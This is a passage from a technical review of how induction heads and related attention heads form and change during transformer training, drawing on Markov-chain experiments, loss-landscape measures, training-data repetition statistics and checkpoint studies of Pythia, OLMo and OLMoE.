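During a plateau, a model may also rely on a simpler solution that works fairly well. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this with Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of 100 symbols, mostly of two or three kinds. Each sequence came from a chain with its own random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence.

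Take the sequence A B A B A A B A. A model that only counts symbols finds three Bs among eight and gives B a probability of about 0.38. A better model looks at what followed each earlier A, which was B three times and A once. With two possible symbols and all transition probabilities equally likely in advance, the best estimate for B is:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{3 + 1}{4 + 2} \approx 0.67$$

An induction head can estimate which symbol will follow the current symbol, A, by attending to every symbol that followed an earlier A. Edelman and colleagues call a head that does this a statistical induction head. During training, their models first gave all symbols equal probability, then predicted from the counts of single symbols, and after a long plateau switched quickly to the counts of symbol pairs. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the switch came at different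 times. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the model went through four stages, with the added stage using counts of symbol triples.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the single-symbol solution was a useful step or an obstacle. They trained models on chains in which both symbols are equally common in the long run, so counting them does not help. These models learned the pair statistics much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the simpler solution delays the better one. But changing the data also affects the gradients in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having the simpler solution available.

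A simplified model gives a possible reason for the delay. It has one weight for each distance that the first layer can look back, and a matrix that does the second layer's matching. The first gradient step moves the matching matrix in the right direction, but in the first layer it mostly strengthens attention to the current token. With this attention pattern, the model just counts symbols if the matching is still weak. Attention to the previous token becomes strongest only at the next step, when the matching is partly right.

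The calculation also predicted that, during training, the first layer should favour attending an odd number of tokens back, although only a distance of one is useful for the task. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss, which is good evidence for the calculation. The calculation explains the long plateau less well, because the simplified model spends little or no time on a plateau. Their proof that two gradient steps reach the right solution also requires switching to specially chosen data between the steps.

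*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points to another limit of Edelman and colleagues' work, which assumes unlimited data. Their model sees a new chain every time, so it has nothing to memorise, whereas a language model can learn from its corpus which words usually follow which.

### The geometry of the loss

Another line of research looks for stages in training without first deciding which parts to measure. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely a model's parameters can vary without raising its loss. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as ε does:

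$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single parameter *w* with loss *w*², λ is ½, and for the flatter loss *w*⁴ it is ¼. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore means that many changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, and one can also read λ as a measure of the model's complexity.

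Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by randomly sampling parameters near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They did this throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs, trained on text from the Pile. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped changing, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

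| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three and four tokens, and begins to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn in context |

The fifth and last stage showed no clear change. In the second stage, the heads that would become previous-token heads and induction heads were already beginning to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. This fits the idea that the parts develop for some time before the ability appears. The stage in which induction heads form also lasts as long as all the earlier stages together, so "sudden" does not mean within a few steps.

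The theory behind the coefficient also offers an explanation for abrupt change. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of *n*ℓ + λ log *n*, where ℓ is the loss per example and λ is the coefficient. In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 2.00 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 1.99 and λ = 20. The simple solution is preferred until about 9,100 examples. Within roughly 1,000 examples around that point, the odds shift from 100 to 1 in its favour to 100 to 1 against it.

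It is an open question whether this applies to gradient descent, since training follows one path through the parameters and does not weigh all solutions against each other. The coefficient also fell while previous-token heads were forming, and Hoogland and colleagues could not fully explain why. They leave it to later work to establish that changes in the geometry cause changes in the model, despite the word "drives" in their title.

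Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the measure to single heads in the same kind of model. They varied only one head's weights, or measured the loss on a different kind of text. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape recovered the types of head the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low values, and heads that memorise many common phrases ended with high ones.

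The two induction heads finished with nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Disabling that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, so the coefficients reflected a real difference between the heads. Their absolute values are less reliable because the estimate assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training. Wang and colleagues trust only how the estimate ranks the heads. The measure is more useful for locating a change than for explaining why heads form suddenly.

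### Does this carry over to natural text?

The clamping experiments, the three-number model and the Markov chain studies all use synthetic tasks, and they followed induction heads only in models without MLPs. Singh and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues also compute the loss only on the final label, so every update trains the model on the task that the induction head solves. In a language model, most of the gradient comes from predictions unrelated to induction.

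A more specific reason for caution is that the parts develop in a different order in different models. In the models of Muşat and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues, the later layer starts to learn the solution first, and attention to the previous token develops last. In Hoogland and colleagues' work on text from the Pile, previous-token heads formed first, probably because knowing the previous token helps to complete common phrases in ordinary text, even without induction. Some first-layer heads had begun to attend more to the previous token while the model was learning such phrases.

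If that is right, at least one part of an induction head is useful on its own. Training on natural text would supply the previous-token step early, much as a clamp does. When Singh and colleagues supplied this step in their experiments, the drop in loss became sharper but did not disappear, because matching and copying still had to develop together. The explanation could therefore still hold, but with two parts that depend on each other instead of three.

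None of these studies clamps a model while it trains on natural text. The closest experiment is probably the "smeared key" architecture of Olsson and colleagues, which builds in the previous token's identity but leaves the model to learn matching and copying. Supplying matching and copying as well, one at a time, would show whether they cause the delay in a language model too. Edelman and colleagues also leave open how much induction heads are delayed by simpler solutions in natural language, where a model has many more of these solutions to learn first.

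## What must training text contain for induction heads to form?

An induction head lowers the loss only if the training text contains repetition and if, as Olsson and colleagues note, patterns from early in the context still hold later. Aoyama and colleagues expressed these conditions as two numbers and varied both to find out how much repetition a corpus needs before a language model forms induction heads.

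### Frequency and reliability

Frequency, written P(A, B, …, A), is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability, written P(B | A, B, …, A), is the share of these repeated tokens after which the text continues as it did after an earlier occurrence. For a sequence of *n* tokens:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} \max(c(w) - 1,\, 0), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{b} \max(c(b) - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_{w} \max(c(w) - 1,\, 0)}$$

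Here *w* runs over all tokens, *b* runs over all pairs of adjacent tokens, and *c* is the number of times each occurs in the sequence.

If each word is one token, the invented text "the old dog saw the old cat and the dog ran off" has twelve tokens, four of which repeat an earlier token.

| Repeated token | Position | Next token | Next token after earlier occurrences | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
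| the | 5 | old | old | Yes |
| old | 6 | cat | dog | No |
| the | 9 | dog | old, old | No |
| dog | 10 | ran | saw | No |

The frequency is 4/12, or about 0.33, and the reliability is 1/4, or 0.25. A head that copied the earlier continuation after every repeated token would therefore be right about a quarter of the time.

### How much repetition is enough?

Aoyama and colleagues generated their own training text so that they could set the two values freely. They counted how often each token follows another in English web text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and sampled sequences of 64 tokens from these counts. The first half of each sequence contains no repeats. In the second half, they controlled how often tokens recur (frequency) and how often their earlier continuations recur with them (reliability). They trained one two-layer model on each of the 60 combinations of ten frequencies,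 from 0.01 to 0.9, and six reliabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9.

At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or higher, but not when it was 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. A logistic formula describes the best prefix-matching score in each model fairly well, with a typical error of about 0.14:

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472 \ln P_A + 1.251 \ln P_B + 2.322)\big)$$

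*P*_A is the frequency and *P*_B the reliability. The predicted score is 0.5 when the inner bracket is zero, which gives the boundary

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, for example, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.156 × 10^0.378 ≈ 0.156 × 2.39 ≈ 0.37.

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 |
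| 0.01 | 0.89 |

Doubling the reliability makes up for a sixfold fall in frequency. Induction heads can still form below the boundary, however. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the formula predicts a score of only 0.24, but Aoyama and colleagues count induction heads as having formed there.

Reliability matters more than frequency because it determines how often copying predicts the right token. The number of repeated pairs per token is frequency times reliability, so a corpus with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 has as many repeated pairs per token as one with the values swapped. But induction heads form only in the first, where copying after a repeated token is right nine times out of ten. In the second, a head that copied every time would be right only one time in ten, so it would mostly raise the probability of wrong tokens.

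The two corpora are probably not as well matched as this suggests. Whenever the published sampling rule completes a repeated pair, it adds a token that is itself a repeat, on top of those that the frequency setting calls for. The actual frequency in the second half of a sequence should therefore settle near

$$f = \frac{P_A}{1 - P_B + P_A P_B}$$

This comes to 0.53 for the first corpus and 0.91 for the second, so the first has about 0.47 repeated pairs per token and the second only 0.09. A fairer comparison still favours reliability. With settings of 0.03 and 0.7, the text has about 0.07 repeated pairs per token, fewer than the second corpus, yet its fitted score is 0.72, compared with 0.07 for that corpus. The conclusion holds, but the exact exponents reflect the settings of the sampling rule more than the text.

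### Where real text falls

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in real corpora. The table below lists some of their averages, for text split with GPT-2's tokenizer, alongside the reliability that the boundary formula would require. CC-100, which they used for their experiments on natural text, and FineWeb are collections of web pages.

| Corpus | Context size | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
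|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| CC-100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb | 64 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

CC-100 is below the boundary at both context sizes, yet models trained on it formed induction heads at both, so the formula does not apply to natural text as it stands. One likely reason is that the sampling rule gives every token the same reliability. In real text, the second half of a rare name follows the first half almost every time, while the word after "the" usually changes. A model could learn to copy in the reliable cases even if average reliability is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much reliability varies between words. The real-text models also had a larger vocabulary, and their text could repeat anywhere in the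 context, not only in the second half.

The tokenizer also affects these numbers. If it splits "Okafor" into three pieces, a second mention of the name adds three repeated tokens, and the first two reliably predict the piece that follows. If the name is a single token, a second mention adds only one repeated token, and there is no next piece to predict. In 64-token stretches of CC-100, average reliability is 0.09 with the T5 tokenizer (about 32,000 tokens) and 0.06 with the Llama 3 tokenizer (about 128,000).

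The Pile's high values are also partly due to the tokenizer. In stretches of four tokens, its frequency is 0.08 with GPT-2's tokenizer but 0.008 with Llama 3's. This is probably because GPT-2's tokenizer often encodes each space in an indented line of code separately, so that a row of spaces counts as many reliable repeats. Aoyama and colleagues did not train models with the other tokenizers, so nobody knows how much such repeats help induction heads form.

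### Nine artificial languages

The 60 corpora all took their word-to-word statistics from English, so they cannot show which features of English matter. For a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built their own tables of transition probabilities and varied three features:

- **Local dependency:** whether the current token affects which token comes next.
- **Categories:** whether tokens fall into groups with similar continuations, as adjectives do.
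- **Overall distribution:** whether token frequencies are uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, as in natural language, a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

Without local dependency, all tokens have the same continuations, so they cannot form separate categories. This leaves nine possible languages. Aoyama and colleagues then added repetition using the same sampling rule as before. The results by prefix-matching score were as follows.

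| Language | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian, with dependency and categories | No heads | Heads | Heads |
| The other five with dependency | No heads | No heads | Heads |
| The three without dependency | No heads | No heads | No heads |

The skewed distribution and the categories made a difference only near the boundary. Induction heads formed without either when the language had plenty of reliable repetition, and having both did not help when there was too little repetition.

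The experiment does not establish that induction requires local dependency. At the highest repetition setting, some models trained on languages without local dependency showed induction-like behaviour by other measures, such as logit attribution and prediction accuracy on repeated sequences. Aoyama and colleagues cannot explain the mismatch and suggest that a different mechanism may be at work. The training text for these models was also not truly free of dependency, since a rule that repeats earlier pairs makes each token depend on what came before. In addition, the languages with local dependency are more predictable, with an entropy of about 6.2 to 6.5 bits per token, close to that of the English statistics, compared with 9.5 to 13.3 bits for those without.

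The study of training dynamics suggests that previous-token heads get an early start in natural text because they help complete common phrases. In these artificial languages, the next token depends only on the current one, apart from the added repeats, so a previous-token head is of little use except for induction. Induction heads formed anyway, which shows that the early start is not required, at least in a two-layer model, though it may speed up the process.

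### Changing the repetition in real text

Adding repeated pairs to real text would break its grammar, so Aoyama and colleagues selected text instead. They cut a corpus into chunks as long as the model's context and varied the proportion of chunks that contained at least one repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply (rank correlation 0.93) and ended higher. When only 30% of the chunks had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

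The finding that repetition has no significant effect on when the rise starts is less secure. The correlation was −0.64, which suggests that the rise starts earlier with more repetition, and with so few models the test could easily have missed a real effect. It seems safer to conclude that repetition affects the steepness of the rise more clearly than its start. The same manipulation is practically impossible at the context sizes of modern models, because almost no natural stretch of 1,024 tokens lacks a repeated pair. A model trained on ordinary text with a long context will therefore almost always have some repetition to learn from.

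Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on unaltered text from the Pile, but left out of the loss every token that completes a repeated pair, which was 31.7% of all tokens. The models still received these tokens as context but were not trained to predict them. They developed fewer and weaker induction heads than an ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the one trained with the altered loss did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained with as many tokens left out at random, reached 93.5%, so training on fewer predictions does not by itself explain the difference.

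This is the best evidence that reliable repeats cause induction heads to form in natural text, because the control is so close and the models are far larger than those on the 60-point grid. It also shows that a model can learn some copying from near-matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which have similar encodings. When Şahin and colleagues left out near-matches as well as exact matches, accuracy on random repeats at the end of training was 89% below the ordinary model's, compared with 66% below when they left out only exact matches. Part of the extra drop may come from removing more tokens, 52.5% of the total. Frequency and reliability count only exact matches, so they don't capture what a model learns from near-matches.

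Counts of repeated pairs also leave out the text around them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to individual training texts, found that repeated pairs and triples had a weaker effect when inserted without using its ranking of influential texts.

Repetitive text encourages copying, but the number of induction heads that form also depends on architecture, because a model can copy in other ways. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a separate component for copying. These models copied better than standard models, but had 4 induction heads on a test sequence of 128 tokens, while the standard models had 13 to 15.

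### Clustered, varied and skewed data

An earlier paper, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), tested the idea that the statistics of training data decide whether a model learns from its context. A 12-layer transformer was given eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look them up in the context. To tell which it had learned, Chan and colleagues tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels, and on familiar characters that were missing from the context.

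Several properties of the data favoured looking up the answer:

- **Burstiness:** in a bursty sequence, the character in question appeared three times among the eight examples. The more of the training sequences were bursty, the more the model relied on the context.
- **Many rare classes:** raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 made each one rarer and harder to memorise.
- **Changing meanings:** it helped if a character had several possible labels, with only one of them in use in any given sequence.
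- **Variation within a class:** different drawings of the same character also encouraged use of the context, although they made the task harder.

Most of these changes made memorisation worse, but a skewed distribution was an exception. With a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, close to that of natural languages, the model memorised the common characters and still learned to look up new ones. Recurrent networks trained on the same data never learned to use the context.

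Chan and colleagues measured accuracy and did not look for induction heads. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a classifier on top. The ability to use the context appeared abruptly, together with the attention patterns of an induction head. Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model of an induction head that has only two adjustable parameters, and the simplified network responded to the data in the same ways.

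Reddy explains these effects as a race between memorisation and the induction head. More classes and more variation slow down memorisation, while more copies of the right item in the context speed up the induction head. Once either solution brings the loss close to zero, training no longer favours learning the other. Under a Zipfian distribution, the model memorises the common classes, but the many rare ones still contribute loss that it can reduce by using the context.

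Of these properties, burstiness carries over most directly to language modelling. A bursty sequence has higher frequency and higher reliability, and Aoyama and colleagues regard these two measures as a more precise version of burstiness. Skew carries over only weakly, since it mattered only near the boundary. The race between memorisation and the induction head probably applies less to language models. In Reddy's network, memorisation always won if any sequences were not bursty, because the induction head could not then bring the loss to zero. Copying cannot predict most tokens in natural text either, yet induction heads still form in language models. A language model's loss never gets close to zero, so after the model learns either memorised phrases or copying, learning the other can still reduce the loss.

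A larger vocabulary could either help or hinder the formation of induction heads. More classes helped Chan and colleagues' model to use the context because they made memorisation harder. But in Zucchet and colleagues' associative recall task, the time the model took to start learning recall grew with the vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so doubling the vocabulary made it about 1.7 times as long. A language model can memorise common phrases but has to look up rare names in the context, so either effect could dominate. Aoyama and colleagues used the same vocabulary size for all their artificial text, so their results don't settle the question.

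## Do the same heads go on doing induction?

Only some induction heads go on doing induction. Xu's single-author preprint, which dates induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, followed every attention head in one model from each family to the end of training. All three models have induction heads both early and late, but several of the strongest early ones stop attending to the right token, and other heads start doing so much later. This matters for tracing a head to its training data, because an induction head in the finished model may not have been doing induction when the ability first appeared.

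### How Xu picks out induction heads

The study covers Pythia 1B, with 128 attention heads, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, with 256 each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu sampled up to ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

The test has 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a pair A B among filler and ends with a second A, after which the model should predict B. For every head, Xu computes a selectivity ratio at that last position:

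$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to B}}{\text{average attention to each other position}}$$

A head counts as an induction head if the ratio is at least 50. With 255 other positions, this means that about 50/(50 + 255), or 16%, of its attention goes to B. A ratio of 165 corresponds to about 39%, and a ratio of 3 to about 1%. (The published formula instead divides by the attention that an even spread would give. No ratio could then exceed about 255, yet Xu reports some in the millions for previous-token heads.)

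The threshold comes from a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). When Xu disabled all 11 heads in Pythia 410M that had a ratio of at least 50, the model's accuracy on the test fell from 3.7% to zero. In the finished 1B models, the same threshold selects three heads in Pythia, three in OLMo and four in OLMoE. Disabling them removes at least 94% of each model's accuracy.

That accuracy is very low to begin with, at 4.05% for Pythia 1B, 4.80% for OLMoE and 1.00% for OLMo, which gets only 20 of the 2,000 sequences right. The models are probably much better at induction than this suggests, since one repeated pair among 256 tokens gives them little reason to expect a repeat. Pythia 410M scores only 3.7% on Xu's test. But in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), a study of how attention heads use position, the same model has a loss of 0.52 on an induction test, which corresponds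 to an average probability of about 59% for the right token.

### Most final heads arrive early, but others leave

Two thirds of the final induction heads already pass the threshold at 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE, which is 0.3% to 2% of the way through each training run. (OLMoE has four final heads, so two thirds must mean three of them.) This figure is recall, the share of final heads already present, so it doesn't include other heads that pass the threshold at the same time and later drop out.

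To include those, Xu compares the first set of induction heads in each model with the final set using the Jaccard index. This is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Xu's counts for Pythia imply the following sets, where L4.H4 means head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero:

- **First set, at 6 billion tokens:** L4.H4, L7.H1, L5.H7 and two more heads that later leave.
- **Final set, at 300 billion tokens:** L4.H4, L7.H1 and L7.H0.

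Two heads are in both sets and six are in at least one, so

$$J = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Recall is 2/3 because two of the three final heads are already among the five early heads. The other three early heads drop out. For OLMoE, the published value of 0.29 fits five early heads and four final heads with two in common, since two of the seven distinct heads would then be in both sets.

The sets are so small that one head can change the index a lot. L5.H7 finished at about the threshold, and if it counted as a final head, Pythia's index would be 3/6, or 0.5. Xu tried thresholds from 30 to 100 and got values between 0.2 and 0.5. The overlap is still far above chance, since random sets of five and three heads out of 128 would share about 0.12 heads on average.

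OLMo also has an index of 0.33, but for a different reason. One head passes at the first checkpoint and stays, and two others join it, so the index is 1/3 even though no head from the first set is lost. Xu describes OLMo as gaining heads without losing any, but the preprint's own counts suggest a little turnover between the first and final checkpoints. At least three heads pass at 23 billion tokens, but one of the three final heads doesn't pass until the final checkpoint, so at least one of the earlier heads must have dropped out.

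The individual heads are better evidence of turnover than the index, because some of them change far too much for the choice of threshold to matter.

| Model | Head | Early selectivity | Final selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L4.H4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | L5.H7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia 1B | L7.H0 | below 50 | 113 |
| OLMo 1B | L12.H8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L7.H15 | 165 | 3 |
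| OLMoE 1B-7B | L6.H1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L9.H8 | 25 | 165 |

L7.H15 and L6.H1 were the two most selective induction heads at OLMoE's first published checkpoint, but neither showed any induction pattern by the end of training.

Nobody has found a way to tell early on which heads will keep doing induction. Xu also measured how much each head's output varies across the test sequences. In Pythia's L4.H4, this variation rose about tenfold between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head attended to B at all. But it also rose in the heads that later stopped doing induction, then fell as they lost the pattern. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* similarly found that in two smaller Pythia models, the weights before previous-token heads formed did not predict which heads would take that role.

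### What happens to the heads that leave

According to Xu, a head that stops doing induction becomes either an attention sink or a duplicate-token head. An attention sink places most of its attention on the first token, regardless of the text. All three heads that left Pythia's first set became attention sinks, as did L10.H2 in OLMoE. L7.H15 and L6.H1 became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier A instead of the B after it. Xu's classes do not include function vector heads, which former induction heads may also become.

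Xu disabled these heads to see whether the model still needed them. The table gives the change in accuracy on the induction test, in percentage points. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the final effect and that of random heads in the same layers, based on four to eight random draws.

| Model | Heads disabled | When induction heads first appear | End of training | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
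| Pythia 1B | Three early heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | Final induction heads | – | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | All early heads that left | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE | L6.H1, now a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE | L10.H2, now a sink | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | Heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |

The heads that became sinks no longer matter for this test, but L6.H1 still does, even though it has completely lost the induction pattern. OLMoE contains an example of each outcome, so the difference cannot be explained only by whether a model is dense or mixture-of-experts. The heads that passed the threshold late already had a small effect before then, so some of the turnover is more gradual than it appears from the lists of heads.

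The results for single heads are more convincing than those for groups. In the companion paper, disabling one set of four random heads in the same layers as OLMoE's final induction heads removed 3.5 of the model's 4.8 points. But disabling eight other random sets, matched to all heads with an induction ratio of at least 10, left accuracy at 6.73% on average and never below 3.85%. The comparison depends heavily on which random heads are drawn, and Xu gives only the sign of the z-score for groups in this model. The claim that duplicate-token heads still matter therefore depends mostly on L6.H1, because Xu did not report a separate test of L7.H15.

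Ablating random heads has even less predictable effects in Pythia. Ablating one random set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight other sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%. Xu looked for a cause but found none. The change of +0.3 points from ablating the former induction heads is therefore weak evidence that they do nothing. The drop of 10.2 points at the earlier checkpoint is harder to dismiss, and it implies that accuracy there was at least 10.2%. By the end of training, Pythia was less than half as accurate on this test as it had been at that checkpoint, so Xu's statement that the ability is stable while the heads change needs some qualification.

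A head can be an attention sink and still do induction. In Pythia 410M, head L11.H14 attends mainly to the first token, with a ratio of 287, but also has an induction ratio of 124. Disabling that head alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test. Becoming a sink can also affect a model's predictions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gave single heads in early Pythia checkpoints the attention patterns they would have later in training. Many of the heads whose new pattern had the largest effect were sinks. A head may help the model by no longer adding unhelpful information, even if removing the head afterwards changes little.

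### Is duplicate detection a step of induction?

Xu explains L6.H1's continued importance by treating duplicate detection as part of induction, in which one head finds the earlier A and another copies what followed it. On this view, L6.H1 changed roles but stayed in the circuit. The best evidence is L3.H15 in OLMoE, which was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never an induction head. Disabling it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

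But the standard account has no such step, because the induction head finds B directly through the previous-token head's record. There is good evidence for this route in the same models. In the companion paper, disabling the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. In OLMoE, however, disabling the one set of random heads used for comparison caused much of the same drop.

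*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tests this more precisely by removing only the part of a head's attention that depends on direction. A previous-token head relies on this part to find the position just before the current one. Removing it from one previous-token head in Pythia 410M raised the induction loss from 0.52 to 2.24. Of the model's 384 heads, this one had both the highest previous-token score and the largest effect. In Pythia 1.4B and Llama-3-8B, the largest effect also came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads.

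Olsson and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 uses an alternative mechanism, which begins with a duplicate-token head that finds the earlier A. This mechanism needs positional information in the residual stream. OLMoE uses position only when it computes attention scores, so a duplicate-token head there cannot simply copy the position of A from the stream.

L3.H15 might help in another way, by signaling that the current token is a repeat, which would make later heads more likely to copy. Or it might support the model's processing more generally. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that disabling OLMoE's previous-token heads did more damage than disabling any other group of heads on three of four quite different tasks. A large effect on one task therefore does not show that a head belongs to a circuit specific to that task.

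The ablations show that OLMoE needs some duplicate-token heads to do well on this test, but they don't show that the induction heads read those heads' output. A direct test would change L3.H15's output only where the induction heads read it, and check whether they still attend to B. Layer order already rules out some connections. L6.H1 cannot pass information to the final induction head in layer 5, though it could pass information to the three in layers 7, 9 and 12.

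### Attention sinks form later

In OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks become common much later than induction heads. Xu counts a head as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times the baseline and no other pattern is stronger. The table shows the first sampled checkpoint at which each model reaches each milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
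| At least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| 30% of heads are sinks | 80 billion | 264 billion | 104 billion |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Xu's main result is that sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as induction heads. This comes from comparing the first and last rows, which gives a factor of about 11 for OLMo and 21 for OLMoE. But these rows measure very different amounts of change, since the first requires only three heads and the last requires 128 in each model. With the 10% milestone, the factor for OLMoE is only 2. The choice of milestone matters less for OLMo, because its share of sinks jumps from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens.

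Pythia's results cannot show which came first, because induction heads and the first 10% of sinks appear at the same sampled checkpoint. That checkpoint is at step 3,000, or 6 billion tokens, and the previous one is at step 512, or about 1 billion. Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, but Xu left them out of the main comparison. In a separate check of the threshold at step 1,000, one head had an induction ratio of 125, so induction heads exist in Pythia 1B by 2 billion tokens. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* used 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M and found that induction heads form between 1 and 4 billion tokens, just after previous-token heads.

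Counting sinks at the two omitted checkpoints might settle the order, but it would not show the transition in detail. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found Pythia's checkpoints too far apart for that, and its experiment instead used a small transformer with more frequent checkpoints.

Unlike induction heads, sinks rarely switch to another role. The number of heads with a first-token ratio of at least 50 rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head left the class. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers, and none appeared in the first two layers of any model. The set of heads that attend to the current token changed much more in OLMoE. It grew from 37 to 44 heads as 22 left and 29 joined, which gives a Jaccard index of 15/66, or about 0.23.

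The growth of sinks during training is better established than its exact timing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found that sinks become more pronounced as training continues, and that they appear even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. In the paper's small models, a lower learning rate made sinks weaker, even with more training steps to compensate. This effect makes it hard to attribute the different curves in Xu's three models to their data or architecture.

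### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar turnover in other kinds of head, while the overall method stayed the same. They searched Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks. In Pythia 160M, head L4.H6 acted as a name-mover head from about 4 billion tokens into training, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, L5.H9, raised the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as L11.H0 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

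To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues studied sentences like the earlier example in which Tom hands Anna a book. They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint and measured how much of the effect at each of three steps came from the expected types:

1. Induction and duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name.
2. Other heads use this signal to turn the name-mover heads away from that name.
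3. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads act on the model's output.

The expected types accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step, and generally for more than half at the other steps. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

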